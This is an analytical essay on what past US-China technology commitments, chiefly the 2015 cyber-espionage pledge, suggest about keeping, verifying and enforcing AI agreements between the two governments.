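# What compliance with past US-China technology commitments predicts for AI agreements

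## What the two governments have promised each other on AI

The United States and China have made each other promises about technology for decades, on subjects including commercial hacking, fentanyl ingredients, missile and nuclear exports, inspections of exported goods, rare earths, and how their armed forces behave near one another. Since 2024, and mostly in 2026, they have added promises about artificial intelligence. These are too recent to have much of a record, so anyone judging whether a new AI promise would hold has to rely on the older ones. Here, "commitment" means anything one government has told the other it will do or refrain from doing. The definition includes promises that aren't legally binding because the two have signed no treaty on AI.

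### The technology and the fears

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. A company uses specialised chips to train the model on vast amounts of text and other data, which produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight (many writers say "open-source").

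A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that users can alter such a model without its developer knowing, which makes the original safeguards hard to preserve. Almost all Chinese models have published weights. The US government does not restrict American open-weight models either, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged them.

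American officials mostly fear losing the lead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and the administration's main voice on AI with China, said America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By some measures the lead is thin. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford figure showing that in March 2026 the top American model beat the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, a popular ranking of models. Bessent, however, described the Chinese as "substantially behind us". The White House has also accused groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

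Chinese officials have a different worry, that their country's systems are exposed to attack. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up a programme to help selected organisations harden their systems first. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says officials in Beijing first treated Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. She says they later began to worry that American firms could hold powerful hacking tools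 that China cannot get, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure are vulnerable to them.

Both governments also worry that non-state actors, such as criminal gangs or terrorist cells, might use a strong model to attack banks or power grids, or to get help with a biological weapon. The Fudan University researchers observe that this shared threat makes the conversation easier by moving it away from the rivalry between the two states. Even so, neither side likes to look like the one that needed the talks. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

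### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco the previous November. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the American delegation came to discuss the risks of AI, especially its military uses, and what to do about them. The Chinese agenda was broader. The Fudan University account lists technological risks, global governance and each side's other concerns, which for China in 2024 presumably included American limits on chip sales. The talks drifted into politics and trade.

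No second round followed, and the dialogue existed only in name for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations. The Fudan researchers blame the change of government in Washington, saying the second round never got onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in early 2025. Neither explanation is quite enough. Eight months passed between Geneva and the inauguration without another meeting, and two governments that badly wanted to talk could have quickly changed their delegations. It seems more likely that neither wanted a second round much.

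The mismatch in rank could have returned in 2026. According to a July rumour, China would send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, to talks that the Brookings scholars hoped to keep technical. Instead, both governments gave AI to their trade negotiators. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a meeting in New York on 20 September at which Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI during trade talks. The ranks matched this time, but AI was now being discussed alongside tariffs, and trade was one of the subjects that had diverted the Geneva talks.

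### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, at a Pacific leaders' summit in Lima, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' talks on AI then made no progress for eighteen months.

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted talks between the two governments on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

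Xi made the return visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says both governments then announced an AI dialogue, with a session in November, and a direct line for alerting each other to AI incidents. American officials had made the plan for the line public before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line, or what one side would tell the other. Xi urged safeguards during the visit, but Trump was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

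In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the administration expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against "illusions" about how far the two countries' interests coincide. Six days later the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips.

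Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account on the Chinese government's website, does not mention the November session of the dialogue, and neither does the Reuters story about Bessent's remarks.

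The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December (Xinhua, *Russian FM to lead Moscow's delegation at G20 Miami summit*, 2026). Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (5 December 2026). A decision on the two countries' tariff truce is also pending until that meeting, which may leave less time for AI.

### The forms a promise can take

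Governments can make a promise in several forms, which differ in how easily one side can later deny it. A treaty is a written agreement that binds both states under international law, and in the United States it normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A memorandum of understanding is a single text that both sides sign, usually without legal force. A joint statement is a single text that both sides publish but need not sign. With parallel statements, each government publishes its own version, and outsiders have to work out where the two overlap. The weakest form is an official's account of what the other government's leader agreed to in a conversation.

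All the AI promises belong to the last two groups. The closest thing to a memorandum covers crisis communications between the two militaries. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that the two sides had agreed to sign it.

The difference between the two weakest forms matters because American and Chinese accounts of the same meeting often diverge, mostly through omission. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) compares the official summaries of the May meeting in Beijing. The White House advertised Chinese commitments on rare earths, but Chinese officials did not mention rare earths. Chinese officials wrote that a new trade board would discuss tariff cuts, but the White House did not mention tariffs. The Chinese summary called Taiwan the "most important issue", while the American fact sheet left it out. Only the American fact sheet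 mentioned North Korea. The Asia Group suspects that Beijing left out rare earths to preserve its freedom of action. Washington may have left out tariffs for the same reason.

Even a single government can contradict itself about what was discussed. On his way home from Beijing, Trump first said that chip exports "didn't come up", then said that they had.

AI terminology provides a small example of the same thing. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report of the same agreement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, as does the Chinese account of Shenzhen two months later. Few promises would be easier to keep or to check. The published accounts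 do not settle whether Xi agreed and Chinese officials ignored it, or Xi never quite agreed. Any promise that only one side has reported leaves the same doubt.

| Promise | Where and when | Form | On the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima, November 2024 | Parallel statements | Both presidents affirmed it |
| A government-to-government AI dialogue | Beijing, May 2026; again in Washington, September | Parallel statements | Both governments confirmed it |
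| A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Beijing, May 2026 | One side's account (Bessent) | The Foreign Ministry confirmed a dialogue |
| A direct line for AI incidents | Washington, September 2026 | Parallel statements | Both governments announced it |
| Using the term "super intelligence" | Washington, September 2026 | One side's account (White House) | Chinese accounts kept "artificial intelligence" |
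| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | One side's stated expectation | Nothing on testing in the Chinese account of Shenzhen |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Shenzhen, November 2026 | One side's account (Bessent) | Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, with no mention of the military |

The promises to talk are firmer in form, since both governments announced the dialogue and the incident line in their own words. The evidence for the promises about conduct is mostly Bessent's word. Neither government has explained how the military promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

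Lima is the exception, because there both presidents made a promise about conduct. MacCarthy and Schonander's explanation is that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so the negotiators only had to settle when and where to announce it, and neither side's restraint depended on the other's. This probably makes the promise easy to keep, but it also means the promise may have changed very little.

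Experts disagree about whether the two governments should try for more than this. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but he thinks the two governments could build a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too much for now. They would have technical experts meet regularly to compare methods, with each government acting for its own reasons and neither trading concessions. Their caution fits what happened at Geneva, where the two sides exchanged views with little at stake and still did not hold a second round. But comparing methods would create no commitments that either government could hold the other to.

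The choice between these positions depends on which kinds of AI commitment Washington and Beijing would keep, which each could verify the other was keeping, and which either could enforce if the other broke its word. The older promises can help answer these questions.

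## How to judge whether a commitment was kept

The number of past promises the two governments kept would be a poor guide to whether they will keep the next one, because governments choose which promises to make. Treaty scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much this selection matters.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments tend to comply with their treaties, but admit that nobody can prove this by counting. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the staff, money or expertise to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than expected. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits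 chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met its requirement to report how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to report. Critics named this view the managerial school because its members prefer to manage breaches with clearer rules, assistance and openness rather than punishment.

The best-known reply comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agree that compliance is usually good, but they don't think this makes enforcement unimportant. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. Treaties pose the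 same selection problem because governments choose commitments they can keep, and most treaties require only a modest change from what governments would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues call the size of that change the "depth of cooperation". A deeper agreement usually makes cheating more profitable, so it takes a heavier punishment to deter cheating. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, the threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even the threat to suspend it forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

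The two schools are probably describing different commitments. Weak capacity is a good explanation for a breach when a government has to control thousands of companies, but not when its own agencies gain from it. So a judgment about a past commitment has to cover whether it was kept, how much it required and, if it was broken, why.

It also helps to reach separate verdicts on whether a commitment was kept, observed and enforced. It was kept if conduct matched its wording for a stated period. It was observed if the other side had enough evidence to tell whether it was kept (lawyers often use "observed" to mean "obeyed" instead). It was enforced if a breach brought, or credibly threatened to bring, consequences serious enough to change conduct. A government can keep a promise that nobody could observe or enforce. The following seven steps lead to the three verdicts.

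### Step 1: Write the obligation as a sentence that could be false

To judge whether a commitment was kept, we need a statement that specifies who is bound and what they must do or not do. "No agency of either government hacked a company in the other country to give its own companies a commercial advantage" could turn out to be false, but "The two sides will cooperate on cybersecurity" is compatible with almost anything they might do.

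Many promises lack the definitions needed to judge whether they were kept. Two months after the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, Mussington asked in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* (2015) whether it protected operational data from critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or left that data a fair target for foreign intelligence. The agreement didn't specify. The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen has the same defect, since "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that an officer switches the system on.

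A commitment can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is usually better for the main verdict because it holds a government only to what it said. People who do not choose a reading first tend to count activity the commitment did not cover as a breach. For example, an intelligence service that steals military plans has acted with hostility, but it has not broken a promise about commercial secrets.

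### Step 2: Fix the period and the baseline

The next task is to estimate what would have happened without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the level of the activity when the governments signed or the trend in the years before as a rough substitute. The trend is safer, because if thefts were already falling by a fifth each year, another fall of a fifth is no evidence that the promise worked. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

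It is hard to decide how far before signature to start measuring a country's behavior. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) examines a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent about four years before signature. A study that started at signature would have missed this drop. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little power to constrain countries and mostly screened for those that were ready to comply.

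Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a government may change its conduct early because it intends to sign, so the treaty partly caused the early change. A treaty can also both screen governments and constrain them. Simmons had earlier estimated that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's figure at 13 points. They attribute much of the gap to technical choices unrelated to selection. In a later review, Simmons still calls the statistical remedies for selection "highly imperfect".

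Such remedies are not feasible with only two governments and a handful of promises. An analyst can instead start the baseline several years before the announcement and mark when negotiations, or threats of sanctions, began. The promise might explain a change that came during the talks, but not one that came before them.

The period also needs an end date. Chayes and Chayes warn that a snapshot taken in the early years can mislead, when governments are still writing the necessary laws. Ending the period after one good year could instead overstate compliance.

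### Step 3: List who could see a breach, and how

The list of possible witnesses for each commitment should include only those who had access at the time, such as intelligence agencies, security companies, customs officers or visiting inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests what the list might contain for AI. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres at once, if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would need less access but better protection against tampering. Whistleblowers and interviews could help check a wide range of claims. Most of the other methods the paper surveys need years of development.

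The number of breaches matters as much as the quality of the witnesses. Suppose a watcher catches any single breach with probability p. The chance of missing it is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all of n breaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A watcher with a 5 percent chance of catching any single breach has about an even chance of catching at least one of 14, and a 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 100. Such a watcher can therefore detect repeated breaches, such as continued hacking or regular shipments, but will probably miss a single act, such as one theft of a model's weights. It will also detect repeated breaches late, since the first one it catches is, on average, the twentieth.

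The same arithmetic shows how much to infer from finding no evidence of cheating. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the other side is equally likely to be cheating or complying. If cheating would involve one act with a 5 percent chance of discovery, finding no evidence should lower her estimate of cheating only from 50 percent to about 49. If it would involve a hundred such acts, finding no evidence should lower it to less than 1 percent. The usual mistake is to treat missing evidence as compliance in both cases. If a breach had little chance of being detected, the verdict should be "unknown".

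The formula assumes that the chances are independent, which they often aren't. If a hacking group uses one technique that the defenders cannot detect, a hundred thefts may be no easier to detect than one. False alarms also add up. A watcher who wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful acts has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of a hundred such acts, so a single alarm from a watcher who checks many acts is weak evidence of a violation.

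Even when an alarm is true, investigators must still establish who carried out the act and whether a government directed or knowingly allowed it, a problem known as attribution. The other side may also reject the finding. Within days of the 2015 agreement, Knake predicted in *Avoiding a Game of He Said, Xi Said in Cyberspace* that if Washington declared a breach, Beijing would probably deny it "no matter what the truth is". Knake wanted an independent organisation to track requests for help with cybercrime investigations and publish an annual scorecard.

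### Step 4: Look for other causes

Conduct may improve after a promise for reasons other than the promise. Mussington lists several possible reasons why China agreed to condemn commercial hacking in 2015. The threat of American sanctions may have worked, China's own state companies may have begun to fear theft, or Xi may have decided that China no longer needed the practice and that it was hurting the country's reputation. Any of these could have reduced the hacking without an agreement.

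The explanations can sometimes be told apart by their other predictions. If China had lost interest in stolen designs, theft should have fallen in countries that had no agreement with Beijing as well as in the United States. Britain would be a bad comparison because it reached a similar agreement a few weeks later. If fear of sanctions was the cause, the improvement should have begun with the threat and faded as the threat faded.

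Changes that follow a promise may have causes other than the promise or bad faith. Chayes and Chayes point out that many treaties formally address governments but are meant to change what private companies and individuals do. A government may pass the law it promised while the trade continues. The analyst should use the sentence from step 1 to decide whether to judge the law or the trade. For example, a promise to list a chemical is kept when the government lists it, even if smuggling continues.

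### Step 5: Look for substitution

Substitution means moving a restricted activity to a form, agency, product or country that the commitment does not cover. For example, chemical makers can switch from a banned fentanyl ingredient to a closely related one that is still legal.

American officials have used loopholes too. World trade rules forbade quotas on imports, so when domestic steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement". Japanese producers agreed to limit their own sales, and the United States imposed no official quota. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules. The clearest way to record such a case is with two entries, one for the wording, which the United States arguably kept, and one for the purpose, which it defeated. With a single entry, we would either count every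 loophole as a violation or give credit for a promise that changed nothing.

Negotiators sometimes leave the gap on purpose. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, required both sides to reduce their missile launchers and bombers but let them put more warheads on each. Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. More detailed drafting only partly solves the problem. Chayes and Chayes note that a precise list implies that anything missing from it is allowed.

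How far to search is a matter of judgement, but it is reasonable to look only for activities that serve the same purpose for the same people and that grew soon after the promise took effect.

### Step 6: Record what each side did when it suspected a breach

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gain from a violation. Work on AI agreements still tends to defer the question of consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify what response should follow.

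A simple formula shows what is missing. Let G be the gain from a breach, F the penalty, and q the chance that the other side both detects the breach and imposes the penalty. The breach does not pay if:

q × F > G

If the penalty for a breach is five times the gain, deterrence requires a more than 20 percent chance that the breach is both detected and punished. A government that detects 60 percent of breaches but punishes only 30 percent of those it detects punishes 18 percent overall, so it fails to deter despite good intelligence. For a single act with a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain, even if punishment were certain once the act was detected.

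*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two rival powers that agree to pause advanced AI development. In its example, each country values complying at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and being caught, which restarts the race, at 1.0. Cheating successfully therefore gains 0.7 over complying, while being caught lowers the payoff by 2.2 compared with getting away with it. Dividing 0.7 by 2.2 gives the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, about 32 percent. That is surprisingly low, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The payoffs are illustrative and do not estimate what Washington or Beijing would gain.

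In Gan's model, a response also has to come before the cheater has caught up, and growing computing power shortens the time that takes. In the model's example, it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The record of a past commitment should therefore include the dates of detection and response as well as the response itself.

The formula assumes that the potential cheater knows the penalty, but in practice governments learn it by testing. The Soviet Union placed other radars in doubtful locations before it built a large one at Krasnoyarsk, in breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. Some observers thought the lack of an American reaction to the earlier radars encouraged it to go further. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) describe something similar in tax law. A property developer who is unsure whether the tax authority will accept a profit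 as a capital gain may benefit from an audit, because approval settles the question for future years too. Likewise, a government whose violation is detected but draws no response may conclude that it can do the same again.

A violation can also benefit one group in a country and hurt another, so a government doesn't weigh gains against losses as a single person would. An agency may profit from a theft while exporters pay the resulting tariffs. The side that would impose the penalty is divided too. Japan repeatedly broke the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1920s and 1930s. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of the violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

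This step requires deciding what counts as enforcement. A protest or an indictment counts only if its consequences were serious enough to change conduct. A government can sometimes get results without withdrawing from an agreement. Washington stayed in the missile-defence treaty throughout the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it raised the issue for years and tied it to future arms agreements. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes use the case to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation, though the link to future agreements was also a form of pressure.

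### Step 7: Do the same for the American half

Most of these commitments bind both governments, or trade a Chinese promise for an American one. Each government needs a separate statement of what it promised, with its own baseline and list of witnesses. People who work mainly from American evidence often judge China by its results and the United States by its intentions.

Knake complained that China usually ignored American requests for help with cybercrime investigations. But he also cited a presidential review group's finding that the United States took ten months on average to fulfil a legitimate foreign request for legal assistance. Japan was the worse offender under the naval treaty, but the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. In the 1970s, the United States also put opaque shelters over its missile silos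 during building work, although it had promised not to hide them from Soviet satellites.

A useful check is to swap the two countries and see whether the verdict stays the same. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A legal unit it set up in the Defense Department conscientiously reviewed every test against detailed rules and found that each complied. But the rules were classified and often relied on design limits that outsiders could not see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

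## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for its own firms. This promise left more evidence than most between the two countries, because private security companies were already counting Chinese break-ins. For about two years afterward, many American observers thought China was largely keeping its word, but by the end of 2018 American officials were saying publicly that it was not.

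### What the promise covered

Each government published a list of what the two leaders had agreed, but the leaders signed nothing. The American list, the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The clause covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

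Hacking a company broke the agreement only if the purpose was commercial. Chinese officers could steal the design of a jet engine for the air force to copy without breaching it, but taking the same files for a state-owned maker of passenger jets was a breach. The traces on the victim's network would be identical in both cases. The clause also covered only theft by hacking, so it did not apply to a spy who paid an engineer to carry documents out of the building.

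The agreement also did not cover spying on governments. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), hackers took the personal and security-clearance data of 22.5 million Americans from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, in a breach discovered in 2015. American officials traced the hack to China. But Bing notes in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* that the two leaders never promised to stop traditional spying between governments, and this theft could count as that kind of spying.

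The words "knowingly support" left more room for interpretation. A government that pays hackers to steal from a foreign company clearly supports them. It is less clear whether a government supports theft when it ignores hackers who steal from foreign companies for themselves, or when its officers moonlight for a state company without telling their superiors. Beijing could also answer almost any accusation by saying it had not known about the theft.

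Even so, the agreement was a concession by China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), it was the first time any Chinese leader had recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. Few other governments made this distinction. Two months later the G20, the group of large economies, accepted the same rule, and China made similar promises to Britain, Germany and Australia.

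### The pressure before the summit

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant publicly traced a long series of corporate thefts to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), a report from the Australian research institute ASPI, cites an American commission's 2013 estimate that the United States lost $300 billion a year to intellectual property theft of every kind, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent. Obama prepared to raise the subject with Xi at a summit in June 2013. Then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about America's own spying, and Washington lost much of its leverage.

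In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking American companies. The United States had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues and warned that the charges endangered cooperation. The five men were in China, and none has stood trial.

Economic sanctions were a more serious threat. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in major hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. At the end of August, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Nine days before the announcement, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.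 Sanctions just before or after a state visit would have embarrassed Xi badly. Xi had sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks earlier in September, and Obama never imposed the sanctions.

### Tracing a hack to a government

Attribution alone could not show whether China kept this promise. An accuser also had to show what the stolen data was for.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, explains how analysts identify the hackers. They never find a "smoking gun", so they accumulate small clues. A group may use tools that few others have, leave Chinese language settings in its software, work Shanghai office hours, or take data that would interest only certain buyers. Hackers can plant false clues, but over a long campaign they make mistakes. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese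 Cyberattacks* (2016), some members of Unit 61398 logged in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking infrastructure, which lay outside China's internet censorship.

It is harder to show who gave the orders. FireEye was tracking 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, but it doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. The groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. Prosecutors alleged in the 2014 indictment that a state-owned company had "hired" the army's Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. That looks more like a unit selling its services than a national policy. Either way, the same work would have broken the 2015 agreement had it been in force, because the army is part of the government.

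Contractors make the problem worse. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged a dozen Chinese nationals with stealing and selling data from American targets since 2013, as The Cipher Brief's *Defending Against a Digital Storm* reports. Eight of them worked for i-Soon, a private company. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the orders of Chinese security agencies and sometimes on its own initiative, then offered the agencies what it had found. An agency that regularly buys stolen data encourages theft, but its officials could still say they did not know about any particular theft beforehand.

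The purpose of a theft is the hardest thing to prove. FireEye often saw groups take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and commercial ends equally well. Outsiders almost never see how thieves eventually use the data, and FireEye's analysts said they could not classify such thefts with confidence without seeing that.

### What FireEye counted

FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance in June 2016. Its analysts counted network compromises from early 2013 onward, meaning cases in which one of the 72 groups had entered a victim's network from outside. They drew on investigations for clients, networks that FireEye monitored and data from its security products. They found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

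At the peak, more than 70 compromises were active in a month. MIT Technology Review reports that the number had fallen to about 10 by early September 2015, before the two leaders met. By May 2016 it was below five, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had been tracking 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

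Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) said that China appeared to be abiding by its pledge and reported that such espionage had fallen 90 percent in two years. But about nine tenths of the fall came before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, and described the agreement as one point in a series of changes that had been going on for years.

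A rough calculation shows that the decline in active compromises before the agreement can account for most of the decline after it. MIT Technology Review dates the peak to September 2013, while FCW quotes the figure of more than 70 for April 2014. A fall from 70 to 10 by September 2015 is about 8 percent a month from the earlier date, or about 11 percent from the later one. If either trend had continued for eight more months, FireEye would have counted four or five active compromises in May 2016, roughly the number it did count.

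The agreement may still have had an effect, since the trend might have stopped or reversed without it. Hacking also dipped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought the Chinese might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. Early September may therefore be an unusually low starting point. If hackers were already holding back because their leaders were negotiating, the agreement deserves some credit for the dip.

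FireEye could count only intrusions at its customers and at companies that called it in. The blog emptywheel objected that the company gave no detail on where the decline had occurred, and that victims might still discover earlier break-ins, which would raise the recent figures. The second objection is serious for the last few months of the series, since companies often take months to notice an intruder. It matters much less for the decline in 2014 and early 2015, because analysts had had a year or more to revise those figures.

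In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) tested the result again with two years of hindsight. He combined FireEye's figures with Hackmageddon, a public list of reported cyberattacks, and adapted criteria that lawyers use to assess cyberattacks, such as an attack's severity, how deeply it penetrates a system and how directly a state is responsible. He concluded that China had made a genuine effort to comply and that the agreement, though probably not a turning point, had contributed significantly to speeding up a decline already under way. His conclusion about China's effort is plausible for those two years, but the claim that the agreement sped up the decline is doubtful, at least on FireEye's figures.

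### Why the hacking fell

The indictments fit the timing of the decline best. Prosecutors announced them in May 2014, and the decline began in the middle of that year. Mandiant's report had come out more than a year earlier, and hacking stayed high for months afterwards, so exposure alone was probably not enough. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, thought several pressures had contributed, including the later threat of sanctions. But sanctions became a public possibility only in April 2015, when the decline was well advanced.

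Xi's campaign against corruption in the army is the main rival explanation. If officers were selling stolen secrets to companies on the side, Xi had his own reasons to stop them. James Lewis, a cyber expert at a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was living up to the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption. In his view, ending commercial hacking did little harm to China as a whole but a great deal to individual companies and army units. If so, the Chinese leadership promised to do something it already wanted to do, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described.

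Most of the decline had happened by 31 December 2015, when Xi put the army's cyber forces under a new command. That reorganisation, which people often also credit for the decline, is therefore unlikely to have caused most of it, but it may help to explain why army hackers did not return to their old habits in 2016.

Some of the apparent decline may only reflect hackers becoming quieter and more selective. Greg Austin, who wrote a book on Chinese cyber policy, thinks China moved from collecting everything it could to precise thefts with a security purpose. Michael Chertoff, a former Homeland Security secretary, imagined that hackers' superiors told them to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously. But the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which have sources that FireEye lacks, also reported a decline in 2016. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent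 one. When it announced that August that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese attacks.

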